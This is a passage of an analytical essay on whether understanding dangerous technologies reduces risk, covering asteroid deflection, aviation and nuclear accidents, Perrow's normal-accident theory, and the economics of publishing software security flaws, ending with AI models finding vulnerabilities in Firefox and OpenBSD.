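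For now, that help is limited to fairly small asteroids. People learned something from DART about moving an asteroid the size of Dimorphos, which is big enough to destroy a city. An asteroid 1.5 km wide could destroy civilization, and it would be ten times as wide as Dimorphos and, if equally dense, 1,000 times as heavy. The same crash would change its speed by only a thousandth as much.

### When waiting is costly

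DART slowed Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second, according to *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026). If a similar asteroid, travelling alone, were heading for the Earth and received the same push along its path, the change in speed alone would shift it by about 85 km in a year. The push would also change the length of each orbit, making the total shift roughly three times as large. At that rate, the asteroid would take about 25 years to shift by 6,400 km, the Earth's radius.

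Strickland (2026) reports in *New observations show the aftermath of a spacecraft intentionally colliding* that the real test changed the two asteroids' speed around the Sun by only 11.7 millionths of a metre per second, because Didymos is so much heavier than its companion. Such tiny changes can be enough if people act early, but with a tenth of the time they need roughly ten times the push.

Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait is therefore weakest for asteroids discovered late. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 sent more than a thousand people to hospital, and nobody had detected it before it arrived. Astronomers still haven't found about half of the asteroids around 140 metres wide, according to Nancy Chabot, a leader of the DART mission, in Slovenske novice's *Človeštvo prvič spremenilo pot asteroida okoli Sonca*. An asteroid that size could destroy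 a city. Even 2024 YR4 would have given only eight years' warning.

Keeping a non-nuclear spacecraft ready seems a reasonable precaution against asteroids of this size. It might prevent a disaster that would leave no time to prepare, and it would give an attacker little that a nuclear-armed state doesn't already have.

Comets are a much harder case. Sagan and Ostro thought they might account for as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, or a yearly impact chance of 0.5 in a million. That is five times the chance of being hit by one of the large asteroids missed by a survey that found 95% of them. Comets from beyond the outermost planet may give only a few months' warning, so deflecting one would take enormous force that was kept ready in advance.

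Sagan and Ostro accepted that waiting would leave people exposed to these comets. But they thought civilization could not afford an adequate defence, and that it would create even less acceptable risks. They hoped detectors far from the Sun might eventually give more warning. This seems the right priority, since earlier warning helps the defender without giving anyone the power to move a comet.

### How the premises have held up

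Most of the premises about large asteroids have held. By 2011, NASA estimated that astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide. It also estimated that there were about 1,000 in total, half as many as Sagan and Ostro had assumed, so an attacker would have roughly half as many to choose from. Stevenson notes that no known asteroid poses a real risk of hitting the Earth in the next century or so. Waiting for the survey has therefore not put people at greater risk from the large asteroids it found.

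Sagan and Ostro also expected safer methods to appear, and DART used no nuclear explosives. They described nuclear weapons as "in rapid proliferation", but only Pakistan and North Korea have carried out their first nuclear tests since then. Their claim that misuse is more likely than a natural catastrophe remains unproven, because thirty years without an attack is almost no evidence about a yearly chance of a few in a million.

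People have learned to deflect small asteroids, but nobody has a system ready. In March 2026, Geo News' *NASA crashes spacecraft into asteroid moonlet, successfully deflects its orbit* reported NASA's warning that no other spacecraft like DART was ready to launch. Testing deflection is also expensive compared with searching for asteroids. Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’* puts the cost of DART at $330 million and Hera at €360 million. Before adjusting for inflation, each cost about as much as the 1994 estimate for the entire survey.

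China may be the next country to learn how to deflect an asteroid. Sun (2026) reports in *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* that China is studying a mission to hit an asteroid about 30 metres wide at about 9 km per second. The provisional target is 2015 XF261, and the impact could take place in 2029 or 2030, according to OKdiario's *China plans to fire a projectile at Mach 26 at an object*.

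Estimates of that asteroid's width range from 24 to 84 metres, so at the same density it would weigh more than 40 times as much at the largest estimate as at the smallest. A second spacecraft would therefore study it for three to six months before the impact. An attacker would probably need similar reconnaissance, which would give other countries more time to notice.

Sagan and Ostro thought it "wildly unrealistic" to give the United Nations sole control of deflection, or to spread the technology among many countries so that they could check each other. Nobody has solved this problem. The best plan in the Outer Space Institute's decision guide (2023) involves cooperation among all spacefaring states and a non-nuclear mission with backups. But The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes a worry in the United States that foreign states would misuse the technology if it were shared with them.

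Countries could share their plans without sharing their engineering. For anyone who takes the threat seriously, Founders Pledge suggests that countries tell each other the exact path along which they intend to move an asteroid. A country with honest intentions would lose little by doing this, and astronomers elsewhere could check whether the asteroid was following the stated path.

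## Does understanding prevent accidents?

Much of the worry about asteroid deflection is that somebody might misuse it. Accidents are different because nobody wants one, so findings about what causes them should help everyone without making misuse easier. If understanding a technology reduces any kind of risk, it should reduce the risk of accidents.

Commercial flying is the usual example. Airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to a book review by Downer (2017). At that rate, there would be about 38,000 fatal crashes a year today, assuming the average flight covers 1,000 miles. In 2025 there were between four and eight, depending on the source.

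### From a crash to a rule

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. When the controller cleared the crew for the approach, they took this to mean they could go down to 1,800 feet at once. The controller thought the crew were responsible for avoiding high ground. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

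Investigators concluded that pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other's responsibilities. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, told pilots to stay at their last assigned altitude until they reached a part of the route with a published minimum altitude. It ordered airlines to install an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. It also paid NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Pilots who report an honest mistake usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lesson with the whole industry.

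The alarm measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, in Colombia, about 12 seconds after its alarm first sounded, and 159 people died. Regulators later required an improved alarm that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. In 2025, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recorded only one accident worldwide in which a crew flew a working airliner into the ground or another obstacle.

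Aviation has been learning from its failures for decades. International rules require countries to investigate accidents, and airlines have to report serious incidents even if nobody is hurt. Regulators turn some of the findings into rules, and manufacturers change their designs. Investigators then learn from the next failure what those changes missed, and the process repeats.

### Why testing was not enough

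Testing can't find every fault in an airliner before people fly in it. An essential part often must average a billion hours between failures. To demonstrate this directly, a single test would have to run without a failure for more than 114,000 years, according to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017).

Engineers therefore use backups and calculate how reliable the combination will be. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But a single cause can disable both parts, as when contaminated fuel stops both engines. If one failure in 100 has such a cause, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than the calculated figure.

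Downer argues that manufacturers closed this gap by studying failures in service and changing their designs slowly. Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, and each new model resembles the last, so most of what engineers learned from the old one still applies. Manufacturers delayed or gave up promising materials and layouts so that they could keep relying on this knowledge.

Even a well-understood machine can fail if people stop doing what they know they should. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland. Nobody died, but the seats beside the hole happened to be empty. Investigators later confirmed that crucial bolts were missing. Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that airliners that fail for mechanical reasons usually do so in ways nobody had thought to test.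 But everyone at Boeing already knew that bolts mattered, so he saw this failure as a sign that the company's priorities had changed.

### Thirty-nine times safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the long-term improvement in 2024. They asked how likely a passenger who boards a flight is to die, and counted deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study* gives their results, which are worldwide:

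| Years | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. In 2025, ICAO counted 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one in about 13 million, up from 65 the year before. One crash caused 260 of the 387 deaths, and without it the rate would have been about 26 per billion.

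Fatal accident counts vary so much from year to year that a single year is weak evidence of the trend. In 2025, ICAO's count fell from ten to four, while the count by IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, rose from seven to eight, because the two organizations define accidents differently. IATA's five-year rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

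Crash investigation may be only one of the reasons flying became safer. Barnett also credits extensive training and better technology, such as systems that stop aircraft colliding. Jet engines became more reliable, forecasters got better at predicting storms, and bombers and hijackers killed fewer passengers. Much of this required knowledge, but not all of that knowledge came from studying crashes.

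Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by aviation safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models and can read many of the same accident reports, so the gap probably comes more from differences in maintenance, training, airports and regulators than from differences in knowledge of aircraft.

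Publishing reports doesn't guarantee safety either. IATA found that countries had completed 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as international rules require. Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest rate, at 81%, but their airlines had 2.26 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025. Airlines in North Asia had 0.18, although countries there completed 67% of their reports. Airlines can, however, also learn from investigations in other countries.

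Acting on a finding seems to be harder than making one. When ICAO audits how well countries oversee their airlines, one of the greatest weaknesses it finds is in resolving known safety problems. IATA reports that airlines on its safety audit register have fewer than half as many accidents per flight as other airlines, though this may be partly because careful airlines are more willing to be audited.

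Nobody has worked out how much of the improvement came from investigation. It must have contributed, because investigators found specific faults and certain kinds of crash became rare after the industry corrected them. But this process reduces only the kinds of harm it was set up to find. The MIT study separately estimated that Covid-19 infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022, including deaths among people who were not on the flights. That is probably several times the number of passengers killed in crashes during the study's last five-year period.

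### A wrong assumption at Bikini

The American scientists who exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 had much less room for error. The test was Bostrom's example of a lucky miscalculation. Its designers were wrong about one form of the lithium in the fuel. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts their forecast at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings puts it at 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times the forecast.

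More research might have revealed the error in advance. The difficulty is that scientists rarely investigate an assumption that none of them doubts.

The larger blast and unfavourable weather spread radioactive fallout over more than 7,000 square miles, according to *“Bravo” Both Triumphs and Fails*. It fell on people living on nearby atolls, on American servicemen, and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom later died. The National Security Archive cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout from American tests might account for up to 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. Rongelap's people went home in 1957 but left again in 1985, after reports that the atoll was still contaminated.

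A correct forecast would have helped the people of Rongelap, but so would a larger safety margin. The American authorities had moved them away before much smaller tests in 1946. In 1954 the authorities left them at home until about two days after the explosion. Moving them beforehand would have protected them even though the scientists were wrong about the lithium.

Public anger over the accident contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, as Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledges. The treaty was a remedy of a kind, but it came nine years after the accident and was the work of diplomats. Meanwhile, the bomb's designers had learned that their fuel was more powerful than they thought. This finding explained the accident but also added to knowledge of how to build powerful bombs, so even findings about accidents can help someone build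 weapons.

### The flaw that people forgot

Ignorance was a smaller part of the problem at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Unit 4 reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design. Its operators controlled it with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. In an emergency, they could shut it down by driving all the raised rods into the core.

Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction in the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Shutting down the reactor could therefore increase its power at first, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

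Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania observed this effect in 1983, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers. The chief design engineer told the other plants with RBMK reactors and promised to correct the design. His organization also said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. It did neither, and the advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

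On 26 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl ran a test at very low power, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. They then shut the reactor down, and a surge of power destroyed it. Experts thought the rods had probably been decisive, though they were not certain what started the surge. They also listed other weaknesses, such as a possible pump failure, that could have caused much the same accident.

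To prevent an accident, someone has to discover the danger, tell the people who can deal with it, and get them to act. At Bikini, nobody had discovered the error. United's pilots discovered the danger at Dulles, but their warning did not reach TWA. Staff at Ignalina discovered the flaw in the rods, and the chief design engineer told the other plants, but nobody corrected it before the accident.

The information also did not reach the operators, who did not know that their test could make the reactor explode, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. They had a rule about keeping enough control rods in the core, but believed that its purpose was to spread the power evenly. The computer that checked whether there were enough rods was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer. The operators had not learned what caused an accident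 at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975, which some experts consider a forerunner of Chernobyl.

More research mainly helps engineers discover flaws. Suppose they discover half the flaws in a machine but correct only a fifth of those, removing 10% of all the flaws. If they doubled their research and discovered every flaw, but still corrected only a fifth, they would remove 20%, whereas correcting every flaw they had already discovered would remove 50%.

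In 1986, the Soviet authorities blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and the IAEA's experts found their account plausible. By 1992, the experts put more emphasis on the reactor's design, though they still thought the operators had made serious errors of judgement. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, went further in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators can't avoid, its operation should be forbidden, and that explaining the danger to them is no substitute.

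Dyatlov was not neutral, because a Soviet court had imprisoned him for the accident, but he was right that a warning is a poor substitute for a repair, since people have to remember a warning every time. After the accident, Soviet engineers made the shutdown system faster, put extra neutron absorbers in the core, and displayed the missing measurement in the control room. Some of these changes had seemed necessary before 1986. According to the IAEA, the Soviet regulator had been too weak to resist pressure to keep producing electricity, so no independent body could close the reactors until their designers fixed them.

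### Safeguards that cause accidents

The fatal test at Chernobyl was a safety measure. The staff wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running if the plant lost power. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had already developed a theory of how precautions can backfire, after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

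Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, so there is little time to respond. A post office is loosely coupled, because letters can wait if a clerk falls ill. In a chemical plant, a failed pump might cause a dangerous rise in pressure within seconds.

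In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the results *normal accidents*, meaning that they are inevitable, not that they happen often. If he is right, studying each failure will change how the next accident happens but won't prevent accidents altogether.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If engineers add five safety devices, it has 105. Most pairs will never interact, but engineers can't be sure which ones will.

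At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow thought that safeguards also encourage people to take more risks. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident could be catastrophic.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept much of this but consider it too pessimistic. They object that Perrow treats backups and other added devices as the only way to make a machine safer. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary parts, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. These measures often make a system simpler. Some also work against accidents nobody has predicted, as lifeboats do whatever sinks the ship.

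### Organizations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied what they called *high-reliability organizations*, which do dangerous work with few disasters. Their examples included firefighters, air traffic controllers, power grid managers and the crews of two American aircraft carriers. The researchers attributed these organizations' success to agreement that safety matters as much as performance, a shared culture that lets people on the spot make decisions, constant learning from errors and near misses, and plenty of backups, which Perrow distrusted.

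Dulac and colleagues reply that these organizations aren't a test of Perrow's theory, because their work is neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier's crew can postpone landings in bad weather. The researchers themselves wrote that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing.

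NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force for the Space Shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components, each allowing flights to continue before a problem was fully resolved. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for two decades when, in 2003, a piece fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*, and all seven astronauts died. As at Chernobyl, engineers knew about the problem, but operations continued.

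To decide between the two schools, researchers would have to judge how complex and tightly coupled each system is before looking at its accident record. Otherwise, Perrow's supporters could call any safe system loosely coupled, and his critics could call any organization that had a disaster unreliable. Researchers could then compare plants of the same design under different management. Far fewer serious failures per year of operation at the best-run plants would support the research on high-reliability organizations, while similar rates at all the plants would support Perrow.

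Studying near misses would help settle the argument about safeguards. Investigators could count how many dangerous sequences of events each extra device had stopped and how many it had started. A backup that stopped 50 and started two would be worth having, even though Perrow would be right that safeguards can start such sequences.

Accident records alone may never be enough. Suppose a company claims that its type of reactor will melt down only once in 100,000 years of operation. If that were the true rate, the chance of no meltdown in 300,000 reactor-years would be about 5%:

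(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, people would therefore need about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world has about 440 reactors, so this would take nearly 700 years. The reactors would also have to be very similar, and Downer points out that they are too varied as well as too few for this kind of check. Airlines, by comparison, make about 38 million flights a year.

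An airliner in flight seems both complex and tightly coupled, since its systems depend on each other and the crew can't pause the flight to think. The safety record of airliners suggests that people can make accidents very rare even in such a machine. Perrow could still be right that some accidents will always happen, but that matters less for aircraft than for technologies in which one accident would be intolerable.

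### When there is no second try

Aviation had unusually good conditions for learning. Its early failures were frequent enough to study and small enough for the industry to survive. Pilots could report mistakes without ruining their careers, and regulators could ground an aircraft until its owners fixed it. Soviet reactor designers had several warnings before 1986, but they lacked open reporting and a regulator that could force them to act.

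Fewer crashes make learning harder because there is less to investigate, so airlines now depend heavily on near misses. Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* examines how investigators at five airlines and two safety agencies learn from near misses, according to the review on the LSE website. But it is harder to persuade a manager to spend millions when nobody was hurt than after a crash.

If the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, people have to learn everything they can from smaller or similar failures. They can start with a small version of the technology and enlarge it in steps, stopping whenever the results differ from the forecast. This works only if the large version behaves like the small one. It also requires someone who has the authority to stop and uses it, which nobody did after the discovery at Ignalina.

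A strong container or a long distance from people can limit the damage from an accident even when nobody knows the cause, but someone still has to predict how large the accident might be. At Chernobyl, the enclosure around the core could withstand two fuel channels bursting at once. When more burst, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover and tear open the remaining channels. The people on Rongelap lived about 100 miles from Bikini, which was too close when a bomb tested there was two and a half times as powerful as expected.

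A wider safety margin would have made up for the error at Bikini, and a stronger building might have contained much of the radioactivity at Chernobyl. But no distance is reliably safe from something that can spread by itself, as an engineered germ might. Researchers could still study the germ's parts separately or work with a harmless relative. If those experiments can't show whether the germ itself would escape, the only choice left is whether to take the risk at all.

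## Who gains more from a published finding, attackers or defenders?

Accident investigators can usually publish what they learn, because hardly anyone is trying to cause the next crash. Someone who discovers how to break into a bank's computers has a harder decision. If she publishes the flaw, the bank can repair it, but thieves can read about it too.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose comparing how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. They call this the *offence-defence balance* of the knowledge. They count only deliberate harm, though they suggest that similar questions apply to careless users. They also leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a finding could help attackers more than defenders and still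 be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, either by making the discovery themselves or by hearing about it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*.

Researchers often justify publishing a finding first by saying that another group might publish it too. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what they would want everyone in their field to do. If five laboratories each publish because one of the other four probably would, the finding comes out even if all five would prefer to keep it private. This is a good reason for a field to agree on rules. It is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week whatever she does, because her silence would protect people for only a week.

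Attackers also have to understand the finding and be able to apply it. Some publications contain almost everything an attack requires, while others are useful only to someone with expensive equipment and years of training. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, a description of how a burglar alarm works may show a burglar how to avoid setting it off.

Moderately capable attackers gain most from a published finding, because the least capable can't use it and the most capable could have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle band the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what is published. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even very skilled attackers will gain from reading about it. If the publication includes a program that carries out the attack automatically, people with almost no skill will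 gain as well.

A researcher can partly choose whom she helps by deciding what to release. In AI, for example, publishing a new idea mostly helps experts who had not thought of it. Releasing the code helps people who could not have written it from a description, and releasing the trained model helps people who could not have afforded to train one.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know about the danger a finding describes, and a warning is almost useless when a technology has only one obvious misuse that everyone has thought of. Warnings are most useful when a system has many possible weaknesses and nobody knows which are real.

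How much defenders gain from learning about a danger depends on how many people work on a solution, whether one exists, and how quickly it spreads. Software does well on all three. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair usually removes it completely, and many computers install the new version automatically.

Locks are much harder to fix than software. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out the master key for a whole building from the key to a single room. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except to stop using master keys, and people would have had to change the locks one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where researchers normally publish weaknesses after giving the maker some warning.

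Sometimes no good defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether scientists in the 1960s should have published research on enriching uranium. It would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan build bombs, but it wouldn't have helped anyone build better shelters. Research on making a virus can also mainly help attackers if nobody can make a vaccine against it.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments for openness from computer security. They doubted the arguments would transfer, since many attacks that use AI exploit people's habits rather than software flaws. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, which a software update can't change. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant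 share of cases.

### A worked example

We can turn the framework into a simple calculation. Suppose a flaw will cause an amount of harm *H* if attackers know about it and nobody repairs anything. Let *c* be the chance that attackers already have the knowledge, and *f* the share of targets that their owners repair after publication. Assume also that publication informs every attacker, and that nobody repairs anything without it. The expected harm is then

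*cH* if the researcher says nothing

(1 − *f*)*H* if she publishes

Publishing reduces the harm if *f* is greater than 1 − *c*. The more likely attackers are to know already, the fewer repairs it takes to justify publication.

The table uses invented figures for two flaws. Attackers probably know about flaw A, and most owners would repair it. Flaw B is harder to repair, and attackers probably don't know about it. The last row assumes that the researcher tells only the maker, who repairs the same share of targets without revealing the flaw.

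| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers already know (*c*) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share of targets repaired (*f*) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harm if she says nothing | 0.6*H* | 0.1*H* |
| Harm if she publishes | 0.3*H* | 0.7*H* |
| Harm if the maker repairs it quietly | 0.18*H* | 0.07*H* |

Publication halves the harm from flaw A but multiplies the harm from flaw B by seven. For both flaws, a quiet repair is better than silence or publication, because an attacker must then both know about the flaw and find a target that still has it. The expected harm is *c*(1 − *f*)*H*.

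Publishing a flaw can help defenders, because a maker may ignore a private report if nobody else will hear about it, and owners may put off an update if they don't know how much it matters. Withholding the finding also doesn't always keep it from attackers, who can compare the old version of a program with the new one to see what the maker changed. In open-source software, whose code anyone can read, the repair is sometimes visible for weeks before the maker announces it.

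Researchers in computer security therefore often tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, typically one to three months. Suppose this lets 95% of owners install the repair on the day of publication, and nobody installs it earlier. If the wait takes up a tenth of the time in which the flaw could do harm, the expected harm from flaw B is

(0.1 × 0.1*H*) + (0.9 × 0.05*H*) = 0.055*H*

This is a little over half the harm from saying nothing, whereas immediate publication would have been disastrous. For flaw A, the same wait reduces the harm to about 0.1*H*, a third of the harm from publishing at once. But if the maker took half of the total time, the harm from flaw A would be about 0.33*H*, slightly more than from publishing at once. The deadline should therefore be shorter when attackers are more likely to know already.

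### Does it help to look for flaws?

In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security consultant Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for security flaws did any good. Most people in the field assumed that it was better for honest researchers than for criminals to find a flaw. Rescorla agreed, but pointed out that if the researchers didn't find it, perhaps nobody would.

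He compared a researcher's two choices. If she discloses a flaw, the maker releases a repair, but attackers also learn about the flaw and break into machines whose owners are slow to install the repair. We can call this the public harm. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker discovers the same flaw. The attacker then uses it secretly for a while, which causes some private harm, and the public harm follows when the secret gets out. Disclosure is better only if

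*p* × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

where *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the private harm were a tenth of the public harm, *p* would have to be above 91%.

Rescorla could not observe *p* directly, so he looked at how fast people were finding flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws and searchers are depleting them, discoveries should become rarer as the program ages, and someone will eventually find most of the flaws. If the supply is practically endless, discoveries will continue at the same rate, and two people will rarely find the same flaw.

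He traced 1,391 flaws from a public database to the earliest affected version he could identify. He also examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline in the rate at which flaws were found in any of them. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, half the flaws would be found in roughly three years. Even then, he argued, it was better to suffer the harm later than now, just as it is better to pay a bill later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure would be worthwhile only if a flaw did at least 12% more harm when an attacker found it first. He thought this unlikely because secret attacks tend to become known quickly, after about a month on average by one estimate.

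Rescorla said that the data were poor and that he had not proved the search for bugs useless. When a reader on a mailing list objected that different searchers often find the same bugs, he replied that the question was open and needed more study.

His conclusion also depended heavily on how slowly people patched their computers in 2004, when many machines remained vulnerable months after a patch was available. He recognized that automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive. If they reduced the public harm to the level of the private harm, disclosure would be worthwhile when *p* was above 50%, rather than 91%.

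### The old flaws in OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested Rescorla's claim with better data on a single system. Rescorla's database did not reliably record when each flaw had entered a program, so Ozment and Schechter went through the complete code history of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually concerned with security. They reasoned that if flaws weren't becoming scarcer there, they probably weren't becoming scarcer anywhere.

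"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" examined 140 flaws reported in the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. About 62% had been there since the first of these versions, probably because most of the code had too. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about two-thirds of them by the end of the study. Finding half of the old flaws still took at least 2.6 years.

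The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for flaws, which Ozment and Schechter could not measure. If searchers had lost interest in the old code, reports would have fallen even if many flaws remained. But the developers had also added protections that made some flaws less dangerous, and a count of reports doesn't reflect that improvement.

The study is good evidence that people can deplete the supply of flaws in a program. It doesn't fully answer Rescorla, though, because his most favourable reading assumed that people found half the flaws in about three years, and he still thought disclosure did more harm than good. Finding fewer flaws over time makes a program safer only if disclosure prevents more attacks than it causes.

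*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. New code can therefore undo some of the safety a program gains as people repair its old code.

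### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure directly how often flaws are rediscovered. The rate matters to governments as well as researchers, because intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret to use for spying. Keeping a flaw secret puts the public at less risk if nobody else is likely to find it.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained rare access to a private group's records of more than 200 *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The records covered 2002 to 2016, and the software makers had not released fixes when the group acquired the exploits. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's collection over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a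 half.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to the makers of widely used software and counted how often someone else independently reported the same flaw before the public learned about it. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only about 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, where two of 57 flaws had more than one discoverer. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

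These figures come from a revised version. In July 2017, the three researchers had reported rates of 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They then discovered that some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were the same flaw found twice by Google's automatic testing system or reported twice by one person. Their corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

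The two studies probably disagree because they looked at different searchers. People who report flaws to Google often use similar tools on the same popular products, and Google pays them for what they find. RAND's group wanted flaws that would stay secret, and it may have used different methods. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people often find different flaws with automatic testing than by reading the code.

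Neither rate is quite the *c* in the worked example. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's dataset was small and possibly unusual, and that it recorded how often secret flaws became public. Critics of government secrecy want to know how often a hostile intelligence agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Neither study could count that, because such an agency would not disclose its discovery.

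If we use the published rates as a rough guide, they make a strong case for telling the maker first. With *c* at RAND's 5.76%, immediate publication would reduce harm only if owners repaired more than 94% of targets. At Android's 21.9%, they would have to repair more than 78%. Few owners could repair their targets before a fix existed. The rates are a weaker argument for keeping a flaw secret for many years, since RAND's figure reached 40% over 14 years.

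A secret can also get out without anyone rediscovering it. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a repair for the most serious flaw the tools exploited, but it didn't protect computers whose owners hadn't installed it. In May, attackers used that flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files, to more than 200,000 computers around the world. It forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. An estimate of *c* therefore has to include theft and leaks as well as rediscovery.

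### When AI does the searching

All of these studies describe a time when searching for software flaws took much skilled human labour. AI systems have made it much faster. In early 2026, Anthropic used one of its AI models to examine Firefox for two weeks and reported 22 flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Despite the developers' reputation for care, it must have been there for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for two decades after that. The falling number of reports had not meant that people had found everything important.

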